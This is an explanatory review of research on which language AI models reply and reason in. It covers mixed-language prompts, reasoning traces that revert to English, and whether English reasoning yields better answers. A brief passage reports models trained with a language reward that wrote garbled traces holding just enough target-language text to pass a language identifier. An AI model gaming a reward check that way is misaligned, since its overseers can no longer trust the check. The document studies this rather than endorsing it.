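When a message included a few foreign nouns, the two commercial models replied in a language other than English most of the time. GPT-5 almost always replies in the language of the user's latest message, yet its close successor mostly did not reply in English when that message contained some Chinese. Query-following evidently determines the reply language only when the message is in a single language.

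A Korean reply was more likely when Korean characters made up more of the question. The last word's language also predicted the choice, but the first word's did not. An unfamiliar script can't fully explain the choice, because Indonesian uses the same alphabet as English.

Annotators in the asker's position wanted a reply in English. A Korean reply isn't absurd, since someone who uses Korean nouns in an English sentence very likely speaks Korean, perhaps better than English. But for more than 92% of all the questions, annotators said a reply in the wrong language would at least make them specify the language next time. The artificial questions may overstate the problem somewhat, because GPT-4o chose which words to put in another language more or less mechanically, while real users tend to have a reason for the words they leave in another language, such as the name of a dish.

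The models also often answered in the wrong language when the instruction was in one language and the text in another. The annotators expected a summary or explanation to be in the language of the instruction, but an edited draft to stay in its original language. The five models met these expectations only 57.9% to 68.0% of the time. All five were able to write in the right language, and did so almost perfectly when the prompt named it.

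Stating the rule in a system prompt helped some models and hurt others. The rate of English replies to English questions containing Korean words rose from 21.7% to 96.5% for Gemini and from 24.4% to 41.5% for GPT-5.1, but fell from 75.2% to 26.0% for Qwen. Adding four worked examples lowered the rate to 16.7% for GPT-5.1 and 2.7% for Qwen. Asking the models to choose a language before answering didn't reliably help either. They usually replied in the language they had chosen, so the errors came mostly from choosing the wrong one.

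The habit may come from post-training. In a comparison of base models with their post-trained versions, post-training on preferred answers made Qwen and OLMo less likely to reply in English when English was expected. Perhaps models trained not to answer Korean questions in English learned a cruder rule: if a language other than English appears, use it. The results for Claude and Command R+ would fit that rule too, but the evidence is indirect.

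### Text that has nothing to do with the question

The second language sometimes comes from text the user didn't write, as when a chatbot searches the web and puts a Hindi page into the prompt alongside an English question. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, imitated this by placing a Hindi sentence before 500 English trivia questions. The sentence stated that it was itself irrelevant and should be ignored.

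Llama 3.1 8B used Devanagari, the script of Hindi, in 58.2% of its answers, and its measured accuracy fell by 29 percentage points. Most of that drop came from the scoring, which accepted only answers that matched a list of English ones, so "Oregon" written in Devanagari counted as wrong. Marwah and colleagues read the answers and found that, of the 148 that had switched script and were scored as going from right to wrong, 120 were still correct in meaning. Those 120 account for 24 of the 29 points. The share of answers that were actually wrong rose by 5.4 points, from 41.6% to 47.0%.

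The effect was limited to that model and that language. Llama 3.1 never used Chinese characters after an equivalent Chinese sentence. The other four models, all small and from 2023 or 2024, used Devanagari in at most 1.2% of their answers. Three of them instead said "I don't know" much more often. Qwen 2.5 3B's share of such answers rose from 35.2% to 73.0%. A user would probably find "I don't know" worse than a correct answer in the wrong script.

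### What developers want to happen

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, touches on changes of language in its guidance for voice conversations. Under that guidance, the assistant should not change how it speaks partway through unless the user explicitly asks. Read strictly, this favours context-anchoring, though the examples concern accents and voices.

OpenAI's general rules for resolving instructions could support either policy in typed conversations. A later instruction from the user replaces an earlier one that it contradicts, which suggests following the latest message. But if it is unclear whether the user has moved on, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. The model's own earlier replies carry no authority, so having written in Spanish is not in itself a reason to continue. Applying these general rules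 to an unannounced change of language takes some interpretation.

Instructions from a business that builds on the model outrank the user's. Suppose a bank tells its chatbot to reply "in polite English" and a customer writes in Swahili. If only the ranking mattered, the chatbot would reply in English. But OpenAI also wants the model to consider the intent behind an instruction, and the bank may have cared about politeness and forgotten that some customers write in Swahili. A bank that needs English for legal reasons would have to say so.

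OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as a "best guess" for when neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference. It also acknowledges that OpenAI's released models do not yet fully follow the Spec. GPT-5's tendency to reply in the language of the user's query therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI has adopted this as a policy. OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern matters such as teenagers and false premises. The notes also mention small edits without listing them.

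### Which policy suits users better

The best evidence on how people mix languages with chatbots comes from Curaçao and Aruba, Caribbean islands where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, Papiamentu (spelled Papiamento on Aruba). In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) had 42 university students hold two five-minute conversations with GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick, first about university life and then about local food and culture. The chatbot opened each conversation in English, but the researchers told the students that it didn't know their preferred language and that they could answer in any language and switch as they normally would.

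The students often changed languages from one message to the next but rarely mixed them within a message. English dominated both conversations, perhaps partly because they opened in English. Papiamentu and Spanish together made up 15% of messages about university and 24% of those about food and culture. At least some switches therefore seem to follow the topic, and a model that kept to the earlier language would work against those switches.

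Two older studies cited by Kim and colleagues suggest the same. In a 2020 study by Bawa and others, bilingual users preferred chatbots that matched their choice of language over several turns. In a 2023 study by Choi and others, people who mix languages felt excluded when an assistant couldn't handle the mixing. Bush and colleagues note that these participants also avoided languages they didn't expect the assistant to understand. Neither study compared query-following with context-anchoring in a current model.

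Anchoring may still be what the user wants. Someone practising Spanish may ask in English what a word means but want the lesson to continue in Spanish. A quick English comment from a user drafting a German report may not mean that they want English paragraphs. Kim and colleagues point out that the right reply depends on whether the user meant to switch, which the model can't determine for certain.

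But mistakes are easier to fix under query-following. If the shopkeeper gets an English answer but wanted Swahili, she can write her next message in Swahili. If she gets a Swahili answer after deliberately switching to English, writing more English won't help, and she has to work out that she must ask for English explicitly. Query-following is therefore the better default when a whole message changes language, except in tasks such as editing, where the text itself shows which language the user needs.

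Bush and colleagues instructed both of their models to reply entirely in the language of the latest message, but the models did not always comply. One student wrote in Papiamentu, got a reply in Spanish and answered, in English, "Speak Papiamentu!" Another wrote in English, got a question in Dutch and continued in Dutch. Someone reading the second conversation later could easily think the student had chosen Dutch, so chat logs may understate how often models pick the wrong language.

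## Do reasoning models work through a problem in English before answering in another language?

Many reasoning models do. When open models get a question in Arabic, Swahili or Thai, their thinking traces are often in English, sometimes even when instructed to use another language. For questions in Chinese, Japanese or Russian, the traces are more likely to be in the user's language. After reasoning in English, some models switch back to the user's language for the final answer and others don't. Outsiders know much less about closed models, because developers often hide the trace.

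### Measuring the language of a trace

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 500 problems in 18 languages, with 125 problems at each of four levels. The low level has school word problems, the medium level has exam questions and easier competition problems, the high level has harder competition problems, and the top level has mostly Olympiad problems.

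Researchers use the benchmark's software to calculate two scores:

- Thinking-language consistency = thinking traces in the requested language ÷ all thinking traces
- Answer-language consistency = final answers in the requested language ÷ all final answers

A text counts only if a language identifier detects only the right language in it. A low score therefore doesn't show which language the model used instead.

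Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave the models no instruction about language. Averaged over the 18 languages, thinking-language consistency was about 40% for both DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude wrote about 90% of its final answers in the user's language, but R1 wrote only about 40% of its answers that way. Three models that don't write traces scored at least 96.9% for language consistency on the same problems, so formulas that confuse the language identifier can't explain much of the gap.

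Leading models rarely reverted to English in tests that used stories, emails and translations, but R1's score suggests that this finding may not hold for maths problems.

Consistency also varied sharply between languages, which the averages don't show. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, had almost perfect consistency in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian, and close to zero in many of the others. *HealMed* (2026) found a similar split in 15 responses per language from the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, though not all of the responses contained a trace. All 15 Chinese traces were mostly in Chinese and 7 of 9 Japanese traces were mostly in Japanese, but all 7 Thai traces were mostly in English. These samples are tiny, but the difference between Chinese (15 of 15) and Thai (0 of 7) is unlikely to be chance.

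### Telling models which language to think in

These models might have used the user's language if asked. Shafique and Marchisio (2026) tested this in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, using PolyMath problems in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, French, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. After each problem, they added an instruction in the same language to think and answer in that language. They ran five reasoning models and three models without reasoning traces, repeating the test three times. The table shows the number of languages in which each model scored below 90% on the hardest problems.

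| Model | Average accuracy, all levels | Languages below 90% for thinking | Languages below 90% for answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 20.3% | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.5% | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 42.7% | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 32.5% | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 62.3% | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B (no trace) | 31.3% | – | 0 of 8 |
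| Phi-4-mini-instruct (no trace) | 15.6% | – | 1 of 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (no trace) | 50.4% | – | 0 of 8 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking comes closest to working through a problem in English before answering in another language. It often reasoned in English or Chinese when the problem was in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu, yet it answered in the language of the problem at least 90% of the time in all eight languages. In one example, the model was given an Arabic problem about how much a woman earns each day from selling duck eggs. It started with "Okay, let's see", worked out in English that she earns $18, and then answered in Arabic.

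The other four reasoning models often failed to return to the user's language. The difference is clearest in Phi-4-mini, whose version without a trace fell below 90% in one language, while the reasoning version did so in six. Training a small model to reason seems to have reduced its ability to answer in the right language, although the two versions may differ in other ways.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that models usually reason in English by default and are poor at following instructions about which language to think in.

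### Four patterns as problems get harder

Shafique and Marchisio sort the results into four patterns, depending on how consistency changes from the easiest level to the hardest.

| Pattern | Example | Thinking-language consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the requested language | Phi-4-mini-reasoning, English | about 100% at every level |
| Stays out of the requested language | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, Arabic | 0% at every level |
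| Declines gradually | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Russian | 97.1% at the low level, 86.7% at the top |
| Collapses | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Telugu | 99.2% at the low level, 11.7% at the medium |

The first example is the least informative, because a model that defaults to English would also reason in English on English problems. OLMo-3-7B-Think is a better example. It reasoned in Russian on 99.4% of the Russian problems, but in Chinese on only 11.3% of the Chinese problems and in French on 0.4% of the French ones. The amount of available text can't easily explain the difference, because Chinese and French both have plenty.

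Shafique and Marchisio call a fall of at least 30 percentage points between neighbouring levels a "language consistency breakdown". The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a breakdown in five of the eight languages, for both thinking and answers. With a threshold of 70 points, it still had breakdowns in four languages for thinking and five for answers.

A model can also avoid breakdowns because it rarely uses the requested language in the first place. This is mostly why OLMo had none in its thinking traces. Its answers did have breakdowns, in six languages. On the easiest Chinese problems, 77.6% of its final answers were in Chinese, but at the medium level only 13.9% were. It usually reasoned in another language, switching to Chinese for the answer on most easy problems but few harder ones.

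The language of a trace can change for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Shafique and Marchisio also tested quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters less precisely. One quantization method raised OLMo's thinking-language consistency in Chinese from 11.3% to 44.2% but lowered its accuracy on the Chinese problems from 54.0% to 49.3%.

### Why accuracy can rise as consistency collapses

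Models normally get fewer problems right as difficulty rises, but in three languages the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got more right at medium difficulty than at low difficulty. Its reasoning traces also switched out of the requested language at medium difficulty.

| Language | Thinking-language consistency, low to medium | Accuracy, low to medium |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% to 1.6% | 47.5% to 50.9% |
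| Swahili | 89.9% to 1.9% | 4.5% to 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% to 11.7% | 22.9% to 41.9% |

Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model solves more problems because it shifts to a language it handles better. On this account, harder problems lower accuracy, but reasoning in a stronger language raises it, and the second effect was larger in these three languages.

Another possible explanation is the amount of ordinary language in the problems. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, it makes up 97.4% of the text in low-level problems but only 43.5% in medium-level ones, where the rest is formulas. A model that barely understands Swahili will struggle with a word problem about ducks and eggs, but it may be able to solve an equation with a few Swahili words around it. An accuracy of 4.5% on school problems suggests that poor understanding was a large part of the trouble. The formulas might also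 make the model switch languages if it learned most of its mathematics from English and Chinese text.

Both explanations could be partly right, and these results can't separate them. A better test is to vary the thinking language while keeping the problems the same. Such experiments generally find that making a model think in a language other than English lowers its accuracy. This supports Shafique and Marchisio, but it doesn't show that the language switch accounts for the whole rise here.

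When asked in Bengali, the model gets about half the problems right at the medium level, slightly more than at the easy level, so a benchmark that checks only the final number would record an improvement. But only 0.5% of its final answers are in Bengali, down from 98.1%. Someone who reads only Bengali could still read the number at the end but couldn't follow the steps.

Letting the model think in any language doesn't solve this problem. Shafique and Marchisio let two models do so, but still required them to answer in the user's language. At the top level, answer-language consistency was below 90% in six of the eight languages for the DeepSeek model, as before, and in seven for Phi-4-mini-reasoning.

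### Does difficulty itself cause the switch?

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of difficulty. It uses logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out which people on an island always tell the truth and which always lie. The puzzles contain no formulas, and the researchers made them harder by increasing the number of islanders from two to eight.

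They identified the language of each line of the trace and calculated the entropy of the mix. Entropy is zero if every line is in the same language and rises as the lines are split more evenly among several languages. Across twelve models and six languages, entropy mostly rose with the number of islanders. Difficulty therefore seems to increase language mixing even when the type of problem stays the same. But entropy doesn't measure how much English a model uses, since a trace written entirely in English about a puzzle in Hindi scores zero.

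Difficulty looks to have a modest effect in larger models. On PolyMath, DeepSeek-R1's thinking-language consistency fell only from 40.4% at the low level to 34.5% at the top level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 43.0% to 40.4%. If R1's consistency had fallen as sharply in one of the 18 languages as its small relative's did in Bengali, its average would have dropped by more than five points between the first two levels, unless other languages made up for it, but it dropped by 2.9. The prompts may explain part of the difference between small and large models. Shafique and Marchisio's instruction could have kept small models thinking in Bengali on easy problems but failed on harder ones, whereas models without an instruction may have been thinking in another language even on easy problems.

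### Where the habit comes from

DeepSeek described an early case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and software rewarded those with a correct answer and the right format. Training then made the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average.

R1-Zero's reward did not take language into account, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a reasoning trace. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model having learned mostly from text in those two languages. The reward may also have contributed, because if attempts that switch to English are correct more often, this kind of training reinforces switching.

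For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

Language reward = words of the trace in the target language ÷ all words of the trace

If the target language is Chinese, a trace with 900 Chinese words out of 1,000 gets a language reward of 0.9, which DeepSeek added to the other rewards. This encourages the model to reason in Chinese but doesn't force it to. If a correct answer is worth 1, a correct answer after an entirely English trace gets the same total reward as a wrong answer after an entirely Chinese one, and a correct answer after an entirely Chinese trace gets the most. The language reward made R1 slightly less accurate, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the traces easier to read.

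DeepSeek had optimised R1 for Chinese and English only, and warned that it might both reason and reply in English when asked in a third language. The smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's output, a process called distillation, seem to have inherited the problem. On the island puzzles, Wang, Lange and colleagues found an average entropy of 0.07 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.23 for the version distilled from R1.

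### Rewards can change the thinking language

Later research shows that the choice of reward strongly affects which language a model reasons in. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) used the same kind of reinforcement learning on prompts in a single language, rewarding models for reasoning either in English or in the language of the prompts. When tested in the languages used for training, models rewarded for reasoning in English did so 90.7% of the time, while those rewarded for reasoning in the prompt language did so 94.9% of the time.

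Models rewarded for reasoning in a single training language used that language 51.0% of the time when prompted in a language outside that training. They used the language of the prompt 35.0% of the time and English only 9.0%. Models trained on several languages, with a reward for matching the language of each prompt, consistently matched new languages too. Reasoning in English is thus a common result of how developers train reasoning models, and they can train models to reason in other languages.

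But a model can satisfy a language reward, and score high on consistency, with a trace that a speaker of the language couldn't read. *Think Natively* (2025) used a stricter version of the reward, with a penalty of 1 unless both the trace and the answer were entirely in the user's language. It also rewarded traces that agreed with an English trace for the same problem. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that models trained with this combination of rewards often wrote poor traces full of English and Chinese words, with just enough of the target language to pass the language identifier. One example mixes fragments of Thai with Chinese characters, garbled English and broken formulas.

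### What closed models reveal

When OpenAI released o1, one of the first widely used reasoning models, in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning traces and showed users a summary instead, according to Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. In January 2025, users noticed that o1 sometimes appeared to think in Chinese, Persian or another language. TechSpot reported that o1 would start reasoning in English, switch languages partway through and then answer in English. The questions were in English, so the reports describe a departure from English rather than a reversion to it.

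When Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* summarised the reports, OpenAI had not explained the behaviour. One theory was that OpenAI used Chinese companies to label its training data. The behaviour may have a simpler cause, since R1-Zero mixed languages after training that rewarded only correct answers and their format. But Soldaini, an AI researcher quoted by Gizmodo, said the models were too opaque for outsiders to confirm any such observation.

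Researchers have measured a few closed models that exposed their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose consistency was about 40%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Wang, Lange and colleagues tested the Gemini model on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages and found that it mixed languages more than any of the nine open models they tested. On college mathematics, its entropy was 0.84, while the open models ranged from 0.35 to 0.40. Both closed models date from around the start of 2025, and comparable figures for current closed models do not appear to be public.

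Some developers disclose how they train their models' choice of language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that Mistral's Magistral and the more recent MAI-Thinking-1 were trained with a language-consistency reward. The reward was meant to stop the models from switching languages, not to make them reason in a particular one.

There also seems to be no public rule for the language of the summaries users see. The o1 reports show that a summary's language could differ from that of the question. Even when the two match, the software that writes the summary may have translated the trace as well as shortened it. If the shopkeeper in Mombasa opens the "thinking" panel and sees a summary in Swahili, the model may still have worked out her loan in English.

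## Are answers better when the model reasons in English?

The usual argument for reasoning in English is that it gives better answers, and for open models on hard mathematics it usually does. The advantage is large when a model hasn't been trained to reason in the user's language, but typically shrinks to a few percentage points after such training. The argument for reasoning in the user's language is that users can check the reasoning only if they can read it.

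### Forcing a model to switch

Much of the later work responds to an experiment by Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *When Models Reason in Your Language*. They tested six open reasoning models, four distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two from the Skywork-OR1 series, on 370 questions in 11 languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. Of the questions, 250 are school word problems. The other 120 are much harder and come from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of advanced science questions. Every answer is a number or a letter, so the scoring doesn't depend on the language.

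The researchers first instructed each model to think in a particular language. In a second run, they also wrote the opening sentence of the trace in that language, such as the French for "By request, I will start thinking in French". A trace that starts in French is likely to stay in French. Each cell below gives the result with the instruction alone, then with the opening sentence added.

| Model | AIME: traces in the requested language | AIME: correct answers | School problems: correct answers |
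|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, 1.5B | 49.0%, 86.6% | 4.8%, 2.7% | 28.6%, 21.8% |
| DeepSeek distillation, 7B | 48.5%, 90.7% | 17.4%, 8.3% | 50.5%, 48.9% |
| DeepSeek distillation, 14B | 40.9%, 95.9% | 27.2%, 14.4% | 68.1%, 63.9% |
| DeepSeek distillation, 32B | 46.3%, 97.9% | 25.5%, 17.0% | 70.2%, 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 27.6%, 84.1% | 31.2%, 17.2% | 57.3%, 51.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 32.9%, 95.8% | 44.8%, 29.6% | 75.4%, 71.9% |

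The opening sentence nearly always worked, but all six models then got fewer AIME problems right. Qi and colleagues conclude that larger models lose less accuracy. This is true proportionally, since the two 32B models lost about a third of their correct answers and the smaller ones lost nearly half. But the larger Skywork model lost the most in percentage points.

On school problems, the 32B distillation scored slightly higher with the opening sentence, but it had already been thinking in the requested language on 94.0% of those problems, so the sentence could change little. The other five models lost between 1.6 and 6.8 points. Reasoning in another language therefore lowers scores less on easy problems, though this experiment doesn't show that the loss disappears.

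The averages also include cases where the model was asked to think in a different language from the question. The detailed results for the 32B distillation imply that its 46.3% covers every pairing of question language and thinking language, such as a German question with a request to think in Telugu. When the two languages were the same, about two-thirds of the traces were already in the requested language. The 8.5-point loss may therefore be a poor guide to the ordinary case, in which someone asks in German and wants a German trace.

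### English is not the only fallback

The same results show which language the model used when it did not follow the request. The table covers AIME questions with the instruction alone, each asked in the language requested for the trace.

| Language requested | Traces in that language | Traces in English | Traces in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Bengali | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
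| Telugu | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| German | 96.4% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Thai | 41.7% | 16.0% | 35.7% |
| Swahili | 25.0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| Japanese | 8.8% | 0.5% | 80.2% |
| French | 3.3% | 96.7% | 0% |

When asked to reason in French, the model almost always used English, and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 had the same problem. When asked to reason in Japanese, it used mostly Chinese for nine of the eleven question languages, and used English more often than Chinese only for German and Swahili questions. The model reasoned in Bengali when asked but not in French, which is another sign that the amount of training text doesn't determine which language it uses.

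The 32B model got more AIME problems right when it reasoned in English, whatever language the question was in. This is the experiment's best evidence for having models reason in English. However, the experiment used an opening sentence to change the model's language, which is a crude method and may itself make the answers worse.

In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3.5-4B reason in the user's language by starting its traces with a phrase it often uses, translated into that language. Its scores fell on four of six benchmarks, by about 12 points on both competition mathematics and open-ended writing. Many of the forced traces got stuck repeating the same text, which can use up the space the model has for reaching an answer. This kind of failure may come from too little practice at writing long traces in a language such as Thai, and not necessarily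 from bad reasoning in it.

### Swapping traces between languages

When a model is forced to reason in Swahili and gets the answer wrong, its reasoning steps may be wrong, or they may be sound but the model uses them poorly because they are in Swahili. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tried to separate these two causes by moving reasoning traces between languages.

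The researchers had the 14B DeepSeek distillation write reasoning traces for the same school problems in 11 languages, using an opening sentence to control the language. They then gave the model a question in one language with a trace from another and had it answer immediately. It got 87% of the Telugu questions right with Chinese traces, but only 40% of the Chinese questions right with Telugu traces. Since the problems were the same, the trace evidently mattered much more than the language of the question.

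Next, they translated all the traces into English before inserting them. Large differences remained between traces from different original languages. If language were the only problem, a translated Telugu trace should work as well as a translated Chinese one, so this points to worse reasoning in the Telugu traces. But translated Swahili and Telugu traces usually gave better results than the originals, so the model also seems to make better use of steps written in English.

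The translation software may have clarified some confused passages, which would exaggerate the benefit of English. A trace for a school problem also usually states the answer near the end, so these scores partly measure whether the trace reached the right number and the model copied it. But copying doesn't fully explain the scores. When given Swahili traces, the model answered 26% of questions correctly if the questions were in Swahili and 33% if they were in English, presumably because it could correct more mistakes when it understood the question better.

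### What a reader can check

If the model assumes the wrong way of charging interest on the shopkeeper's loan, its total could be about 10,000 shillings too low and still look reasonable. The shopkeeper would find the assumption in one line of the trace, but only if she could read it.

Legibility is one argument against reasoning only in English. Qi and colleagues say that a reasoning trace in the wrong language may undermine trust even when the answer is right. Mofakhami and colleagues add that only English speakers can inspect reasoning in English, and that inspection matters most in fields such as medicine.

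English traces can also introduce errors, since the model has to translate the question. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports that models generally reason better in English, but that their translations sometimes cause mistakes that reasoning in the original language would probably have avoided. In one example from *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an English trace dropped the umlaut from the name of a German river, the Südask, while a German trace kept it. This could matter when the model is searching documents for the name. Even so, Qwen3-30B-A3B answered questions about German documents no better when forced to think in German than when left to think in English.

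An app could translate the English trace for the reader, which would often be good enough in Spanish or German. This is less attractive for languages that software translates badly, whose speakers are also the least likely to have a readable trace already. Mofakhami and colleagues, who translated many traces for training, warn that traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens and that a small mistranslation can spoil the logic. A reader would not know whether an odd step came from the model or the translator.

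Reading a trace helps only if the model relies on it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested this by changing a number in the last sentence of each trace and checking whether the wrong number appeared in the answer. For the 32B DeepSeek distillation, it appeared 12% of the time in English and between 40% and 61% of the time in the other ten languages. An error that a Thai reader spots in a Thai trace is therefore more likely to have affected the answer than the same error in an English trace. This reliance is also a weakness, since the model was better at ignoring a bad last step in English.

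Qwen3-32B repeated the wrong number at most 20% of the time in any language. The researchers suspect it had seen the problems during training. If so, its answers may have come from memory, and the user would learn little about them from a readable trace.

Nobody in these experiments asked users whether a readable trace helped them. Qi and colleagues say they assumed it would, and that testing this requires research with real users. The argument is also much weaker for ordinary users when a company hides the trace, although the company's staff might still want to read it.

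### Training models to reason in other languages

If models reason badly in Telugu because they have had little training in doing so, more training should reduce the loss of accuracy. Qi and colleagues trained the 7B DeepSeek distillation on only 100 mathematics problems with reasoning traces in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Nearly all of its Thai and Telugu traces then came out in the requested language, as did about 80% of its Japanese ones, but accuracy fell on every set of questions. Using 250 problems recovered little of the loss. A hundred examples seem to be enough to teach a model which language to write in, but far too few to teach it to reason well in that language.

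*GRPO Beyond English* used much more training, with about 256,000 attempts at problems for each trained model. A correct answer received a reward of 1, plus up to 0.5 for the right format and 0.5 for thinking in the right language. A wrong answer received nothing, even if its format and language were right. The researchers compared rewarding thinking in English with rewarding thinking in the prompt's language on nine models of up to 8 billion parameters.

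Reasoning in English still gave better answers, but the advantage was much smaller than in the earlier experiments. In the languages used for training, it averaged between 1.3 and 4.1 points, depending on the model. It was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese and German. The smallest Gemma model was an exception. On easy mathematics, its advantage from reasoning in English was in double digits, especially for Spanish, Thai and Swahili. Training that model on all the languages together reduced the advantage to 6.6 points.

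These averages probably make the other languages look somewhat better than they are. A reward can only reinforce something a model already does occasionally, so the researchers rewarded a language only if at least 2.5% of the model's initial traces used it. For SmolLM3 and most of the post-trained Qwen3 models, Chinese was the only language other than English to qualify. The comparison therefore leaves out many of the cases where switching would have been hardest.

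*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* shows how hard it can be to get a model to reason in another language. Jinnai rewarded Qwen3-8B for reasoning in Japanese, but after 15,000 training steps only 6 of 192 reasoning traces contained any Japanese. A version of the same model that had first been trained on a large amount of additional Japanese text switched completely to Japanese within a few hundred steps, and then reasoned in Japanese even when the question was in English.

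The Japanese-thinking model did about as well as related English-thinking models on most English benchmarks, but worse on science and mathematics questions in Japanese. Jinnai suspects the training data is the cause, because most of its problems were in English even though the traces were in Japanese. In about 85% of the traces, the model began by asking whether it was permitted to solve this kind of problem. Anyone who could read Japanese could easily spot this strange habit, which shows how readable traces can help developers.

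### The same training in two languages

The fairest test is to train two copies of a model on the same material and vary only the language of the reasoning traces. Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere did this with Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model. One copy learned from English traces and the other from traces in 45 languages. On every benchmark, the multilingual copy wrote more than 93% of its traces in the user's language, including some languages absent from its training traces. The table gives average scores out of 100 in languages other than English.

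| Task | Copy that thinks in English | Copy that thinks in the user's language |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 18.6 | 11.1 |
| Following detailed instructions | 52.8 | 50.7 |
| Open-ended writing | 85.3 | 85.8 |
| Local everyday common sense | 72.3 | 70.7 |
| Reasoning about local culture | 42.6 | 39.8 |

School mathematics, which the table leaves out, also showed a difference of no more than about 3 points. Hard mathematics is the exception, with a loss of two-fifths of the correct answers. The cause may be a lack of training data in other languages. The researchers had about 2 million reasoning examples in English but fewer than 5,000 in most other languages, all of them machine translations. Nobody knows how much of the gap would remain if a model could train on as much good mathematics in Swahili as in English.

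Most chatbot requests are not competition problems. For tasks like writing an email or listing ideas, this comparison suggests that a small model can reason in the user's language with almost no loss in answer quality.

### A case where scores rose

*MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used moral dilemmas in English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. The model reads about a situation and a character's values, then decides whether an action is acceptable from that character's point of view. The answer can be yes, no or ambiguous. Native speakers checked that each dilemma suited its setting, for example by making sure the Korean version replaced Amazon with a Korean technology company such as Naver.

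When the researchers forced Qwen3-4B to think in the user's language without further training, its average score fell by 2.17 points out of 100. They then trained it on its own reasoning about similar dilemmas, using only the traces that led to the right answer. The share of traces in the user's language rose from under 1% to about 90%, except in Chinese, which the model had already been using for Chinese dilemmas. Its score was 1.23 points higher than before this training, and 2.02 points higher when the researchers also forced the language.

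Lee and colleagues conclude that training removes the trade-off between readable traces and good answers. This is true for users, since the trained model is both easier to check and slightly more accurate. But they compared a trained model reasoning in Korean with an untrained one reasoning in English. A copy trained on the same dilemmas with English traces might have improved more. In Hindi, the untrained model still scored best when it was allowed to reason in any language.

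### Questions about culture

Reasoning in another language is most likely to give better answers than reasoning in English when the question depends on local knowledge. Much of what people write about Kenyan savings groups is in Swahili, so a model reasoning in Swahili might recall more of it. *Language Matters* (2025) found that reasoning in languages other than the few that models tend to use improved results on cultural questions and made replies less toxic.

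Later results don't show this to be a general rule. In the Tiny Aya comparison, the copy that thought in English did slightly better on both culturally specific tasks. The Japanese-thinking model in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* scored 86.7% on everyday moral judgements collected in Japan, compared with 88.3% for the Japanese model it was built from. On a test of cultural bias, it scored 85.8%, compared with 97.9% for the original model.

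The Japanese model also did worse on moral judgements collected from English speakers and translated into Japanese. Jinnai therefore blames the model's training, which was mostly mathematics, code and logic, for a general loss of social judgement. This leaves open whether a model trained on cultural questions would benefit from thinking in Japanese. Thinking in another language can help a model use local knowledge only if it has learned that knowledge.

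### Where English still helps

English is not the best language for every problem. In *ExpLang*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to choose its own thinking language for mathematics problems written in English. On all three test sets, it scored slightly higher than copies trained to think only in English, beating the better copy by at most 1.1 points. When they forced the trained model to think in 12 other languages, it used them at least 99.7% of the time, but its accuracy was 5 to 10 points lower than when it chose for itself. Some other languages may therefore help with some problems, but an arbitrary one is usually a poor choice for a small model.

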